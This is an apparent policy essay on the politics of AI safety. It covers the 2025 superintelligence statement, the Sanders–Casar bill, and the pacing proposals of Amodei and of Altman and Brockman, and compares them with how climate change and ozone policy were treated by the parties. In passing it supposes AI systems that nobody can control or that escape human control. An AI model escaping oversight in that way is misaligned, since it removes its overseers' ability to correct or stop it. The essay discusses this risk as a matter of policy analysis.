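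An exemption for the military would split people differently. Neither the statement nor the official summary of the bill contains one. For people who fear loss of control, an exemption would defeat the purpose, since a system that nobody can control is just as dangerous in a government laboratory. People who mainly fear foreign armies might insist on an exemption. Those who fear their own government might prefer no prohibition to one that let only the military have superintelligence.

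The disagreement over China is already public. At the assembly, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and stop all chip sales to China, and he put this ahead of regulation at home. The two policies are partly compatible, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes both international agreements and export controls. Cutting off chips might also push China to negotiate. But a treaty would probably require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, which is hard to reconcile with a quarantine.

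### Objections to the statement

Critics can fairly say that the demand's main terms are undefined. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". The Sanders–Casar bill would cover a system that merely matches human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. By November 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", so a court might decide that the bill already covered existing models.

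Russell said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only proposed adequate safety measures, but in the same release Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. The organisers give a better answer in the preamble, where they say the statement is meant to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Mowshowitz similarly argued that such a statement need not ask for a particular policy. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but legislators will still have to define the terms.

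"Strong public buy-in" is especially hard to measure, as the institute's poll shows. In it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can want regulation without objecting to the race, and some of the 95% may have been unsure.

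A second objection is that nobody could enforce the prohibition. The bill at least shows how the government might try within the United States, with penalties that its authors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The objection is much stronger when applied to other countries. The organisers seem to accept that general appeals are not enough. When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on the institute's behalf but said the situation required "practical solutions".

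The third objection is that a disliked signatory will drive others away. A Democrat might refuse to join anything that Bannon supports. The nanotechnology experiments suggest that mixing messengers from different camps helps, and Rice and Bannon both returned to endorse the declaration in March. But the list of signatories can't show how many people declined because of who else had signed. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same statement with Bannon's name, Rice's, both or neither.

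### What the laboratory leaders proposed

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance, and a slower pace at the frontier in general. The same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

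| Proposal | Could companies keep developing more powerful AI? | What would have to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Yes, but not superintelligence | For superintelligence, scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders–Casar bill | After a pause, but never superintelligence | A new agency, rules and federal approval |
| Amodei | Yes, more slowly | Risk assessments, tests and audits |
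| Altman and Brockman | Yes, up to shared limits | Safeguards before each higher limit |

Amodei thinks that pausing AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on their limits. Their proposal resembles the statement's first condition, but it replaces broad scientific consensus with agreement among companies and has no clear equivalent of public consent. People who fear concentrated power would have reason to object even if the limits worked. Amodei's plan gives voters somewhat more influence, because Congress would have to pass it.

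Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

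Casar was unimpressed and said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some safety researchers also wanted more. Lifland argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland would pause research first to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

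Amodei also argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed for the most advanced models but was open to preempting state laws on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Those subjects had brought musicians and parents into the fight against preemption in 2025, so his version of the deal would protect the laws that safety advocates care about most while giving up laws that matter to their allies.

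The September essay had provoked attacks on Amodei himself from the right. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial on a conservative news site, called him the most annoying chief executive in the country and an "effective altruist", a member of a movement whose followers often worry about extinction from AI. Yet the Trump administration, like the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups, accepted some of the specific measures. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had since recommended steps similar to his outside evaluators for the whole industry, and that the administration had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

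## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

Action on climate change once had supporters as mixed as those of the superintelligence statement. In April 2008 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement and agreed that the country had to act. That year's presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, had nearly identical positions on climate change, according to The Society Pages (2016), a sociology website. By 2011 Gingrich was seeking the Republican presidential nomination and calling the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

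### One question, 1997 to 2026

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share who answered that they already have. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| March of each year, except 1997 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
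|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | +12 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +34 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | +36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | +34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |

The figures up to 2016 group independents with the party they lean towards, while the 2026 figures count independents separately. This makes little difference to the trend. Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* also counts independents separately, and the gap still rose from −1 in 1997 to +35 in 2008.

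Most of the early change was among Democrats. The gap between the parties grew by 30 points between 1997 and 2008, 24 of them because Democrats became more convinced and 6 because Republicans became less convinced.

The first turning point was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which committed rich countries to cutting their emissions. It was unpopular with politicians in both parties, and that July the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set no limits for developing countries such as China. But the Clinton administration supported the protocol, and Dunlap describes how conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began to attack both the proposed cuts and the evidence for warming. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues interviewed Americans before and after that autumn's debate. They found that average opinion had hardly changed, but that strong Democrats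 and strong Republicans disagreed more than before.

Pelosi and Gingrich's advertisement appeared a month after Gallup's 2008 poll, and by the next poll Republican belief in climate change had fallen by ten points. Axios (2018) cites Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's research on climate opinion, as saying that this belief peaked during McCain's 2008 campaign and dropped 14% by 2010. Gallup's figures for Republicans were higher in 2001 than in 2008, which conflicts with his date for the peak, but both sources show a fall after 2008. The fall came after McCain had lost the election, when the country's most prominent advocate of climate policy was a Democratic president.

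The cap-and-trade bill of 2009 would have set a falling limit on emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. The House passed it that June by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate never voted on it. Most of the fall in Republicans' belief in climate change had already appeared in Gallup's March poll, before the House voted, although people often blame the split on the fight over the bill. Republicans may have been reacting to what they expected Obama to do. The recession probably contributed too, since belief also fell among Democrats.

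According to Science News' *(Political) party animals*, the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright thought in 2008 that a McCain victory might offer the best chance of winning over climate sceptics. They feared that if Obama won and used the science to justify costly new policies, Republicans might become more resistant.

### Organised doubt and party cues

McCright and Dunlap mostly blame what they call a denial countermovement. It included fossil fuel companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks and their donors, sympathetic media, and a few scientists who disputed the evidence. Dunlap and colleagues argue that Obama's election energised these groups because Democrats now controlled both Congress and the presidency. In 2009, groups linked to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, turned some of the public's anger against the climate bill. Doubting the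 science then became normal among Republican politicians and activists.

Politicians split over the environment before voters did, which supports this account. Dunlap reports that the parties in Congress were clearly divided on environmental votes after 1994, while ordinary Democrats and Republicans still differed by only about 10 points on environmental spending. But we can't tell from one country's history what would have happened without the think tanks. Republican voters might have resisted Obama's policies anyway.

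Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, emphasise a different cause. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism going back to 1986, and used software to track what politicians said about climate change in the news. Changes in scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They concluded that Republicans had become more sceptical partly because they were rejecting what prominent Democrats said. To test whether the cues caused these changes, they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and they report that it supported the same conclusion.

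If they are right, Al Gore may have pushed Republicans away from the science by becoming its best-known spokesman. The two explanations could both be true, because think tanks could have supplied the arguments for doubt while the prominence of Democrats gave Republicans a reason to accept those arguments. Democrats seem to be reacting the same way when they distrust AI companies close to Trump.

Education is a rough substitute for attention to politics, and figures from Dunlap and colleagues fit Zaller's prediction that cues divide attentive people most. From 2009 to 2016, 64% of Democrats without a college degree and 81% of those with one said that warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 35% and 36%. The gap between the parties was 29 points among people without a degree and 45 among graduates. Among Republicans who said they understood global warming very well, 25% believed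 it had begun, compared with 40% of those who said they didn't.

### Who counts as an expert

Voters in both parties say they respect scientists, so it matters whom they consider a scientist. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman surveyed 1,500 American adults using Kahan's two worldview scales. They found that 78% of egalitarian communitarians thought most expert scientists agreed that the planet was warming, while 56% of hierarchical individualists thought scientists were divided and another 25% thought most disagreed.

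An experiment in the same study suggested one reason. Participants had to advise a friend on whether a book about climate change was by a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Its fictional author was described as a professor at a leading university and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract in which he called the danger well established, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled.

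Hierarchical individualists were about 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert when he warned of danger, but more than 50 points more likely to when he expressed doubt. Someone who judges experts this way will sincerely believe that most real experts agree with them, because they don't count those who disagree.

Kahan's group inferred that telling people about the scientific consensus would do little to reduce their disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) that Kahan's theory predicts such messages will increase disagreement, and that this has mostly not happened. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) likewise describes these messages as increasing belief, worry and support for action in the United States.

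People may dismiss one scientist whose conclusions they dislike and still give some weight to hearing that nearly all scientists agree. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited ways of presenting climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects were similar in both parties. So the parties probably divided because their members spent 20 years hearing different messages from people they trusted, rather than because they reacted in opposite ways to the same messages.

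### Rejecting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion is doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this idea in one correlational study and three experiments on climate change, air pollution and crime.

In the climate experiment, everyone read the same scientific statement, which predicted that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, while others read about one based on the free market, such as American companies profiting from green technology. Campbell and Kay asked participants how much warming they expected. Among Republicans, 22% of those who had read about regulation expected at least as much warming as the scientists did, compared with 55% of those who had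 read about the market, according to IFLScience, a science news site. The choice of remedy made no difference to Democrats' estimates.

Democrats in the climate experiment had no reason to object to either remedy, but liberals in the crime experiment did. When the proposed remedy for violent break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control thought break-ins were less common. Troy Campbell told Duke University's news service, Duke Today (2014), that the cure can be "more immediately threatening than the problem".

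The effect on Republicans is probably real but smaller than 33 points. According to Duke Today, the three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if half the people in the largest one were Republicans, only about 47 of them would have read each version, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points. Such a large effect is also out of line with later research on other messages. Before their main test, Voelkel and colleagues, who included Campbell, reran experiments on three highly cited ways of presenting climate change and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. Kahan's geoengineering experiment is better evidence that the effect is real, because it was much larger and also found that the remedy affected how people judged the science.

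Campbell and Kay's numbers fit another explanation equally well. Someone who learns that the proposed remedy is a tax may suspect that the scientists exaggerated the warming to justify the tax. That person would be judging the scientists' honesty, perhaps mistakenly, rather than refusing to face an unwelcome fact.

Trump's rejection of an AI slowdown fit the pattern of solution aversion, since he both objected to the remedy and dismissed the warnings. But his remarks don't show which came first. Democrats could likewise dismiss warnings about a danger if the proposed remedy were to give the Pentagon control of the leading AI companies.

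### Is AI on the same path?

Voters can see some of AI's effects, such as a new data centre or a layoff, much more directly than they can see a change in the climate, and they don't need a scientist to interpret them. Experience of the weather has had surprisingly little effect on people's views of climate change, and Dunlap and colleagues cite studies that found small positive effects, small negative effects and none at all. One reason is that a hot summer has many possible causes. Layoffs do too, so employers and politicians can argue about whether AI was responsible, but nobody can dispute that a data centre is there. Misalignment is more like climate change, because voters can't see it as directly.

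The AI industry's money is more divided than the fossil fuel industry's was. Dunlap and colleagues describe enormous contributions from fossil fuel interests to Republicans, while AI money has gone to two rival political networks that have each supported candidates from both parties. But business was also divided on climate change, and by 2007 many companies had accepted that emissions limits were necessary. Some people who studied the failed climate bill thought environmental groups had relied too much on corporate partners instead of building public support. Safety advocates who depend on Anthropic could make the same mistake.

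Republicans are also more divided over AI, as the fight over preemption showed, than they now are over climate change. But the party was divided over climate change in 2008 too. The Society Pages even says that most Republican politicians supported climate policy then. In 2015, Republicans in Congress voted almost unanimously against environmental measures. So a divided party can unite within a few years, particularly when a president from the other party takes up the issue.

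Data centres divide the parties in Congress much more than AI safety or jobs do, and they are the part of AI politics that most resembles climate change. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, Democratic campaigns against data centres could make Republican voters view the centres more favourably. The local ballot results don't show this yet, perhaps because people who object to a building near their home have a reason that didn't come from a party.

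Foreign competition is a harder problem for AI policy than for climate policy. In 1997 senators feared that the Kyoto Protocol would send jobs to countries with no limits on emissions. An American emissions cut would still have slowed warming a little, whatever China did, but an American pause on AI might achieve nothing if China continued, and could leave China with the more powerful systems. Without an agreement between the two countries, opponents of a slowdown have a better argument than opponents of climate policy had.

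Opinion on AI is also changing faster. The climate gap took 11 years to widen by 30 points, while the gap on Pew's AI question moved 14 points between 2023 and 2025. That shift closed the gap, so its speed doesn't mean the parties will end up 54 points apart. AI itself changes so quickly that an escaped model or a wave of layoffs could upset a party's position before the next election. Politicians faced few such surprises on climate. But the faster pace also gives a coalition less time to pass anything before party leaders take sides.

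The last difference is that AI experts disagree. Climate scientists largely agreed, yet in 2016 only 47% of Republicans thought that most scientists believed warming was happening, up from 42% in 1997. Prominent scientists already hold opposite views on whether AI will escape human control, so nobody would need to invent a dispute. People in Kahan's experiment had to dismiss a well-qualified scientist to keep their opinion, but with AI they can choose a scientist who agrees with them. Because of this disagreement, opinions on misalignment can split by party or worldview more easily than opinions on climate change did, and a person who doubts the danger isn't necessarily rejecting science.

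### Why the ozone layer stayed out of party politics

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. The US government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Ronald Reagan, a Republican who generally disliked regulation, supported the treaty. The Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

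Restricting CFCs was much less threatening than limiting fossil fuels. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Consumers could keep buying refrigerators and would hardly notice the change. Reagan's economists calculated that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the costs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and it gave developing countries more time to comply.

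Ozone depletion shows that an organised campaign of doubt isn't enough by itself to make a danger a party issue. Some of the people who disputed climate science also disputed the damage from CFCs, and in 1995 Tom DeLay, a senior House Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out, but it failed. By then manufacturers had already invested in substitutes, so few companies had much to gain from returning to CFCs.

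The agreement has weakened but lasted. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to extend the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Twenty-one Republicans voted for what was in effect a climate measure. American chemical companies supported it because they were ready to sell the next generation of coolants.

Some AI safety measures resemble the ozone remedy. A few companies build the most advanced models, and customers would barely notice if outside experts tested each one before release. A ban on superintelligence is closer to a limit on fossil fuels, because the companies have raised enormous sums by promising ever more capable systems and have no obvious replacement to sell. Supporters of a ban can suggest narrower AI, designed for tasks such as finding new medicines, but investors would have to believe it could earn nearly as much.
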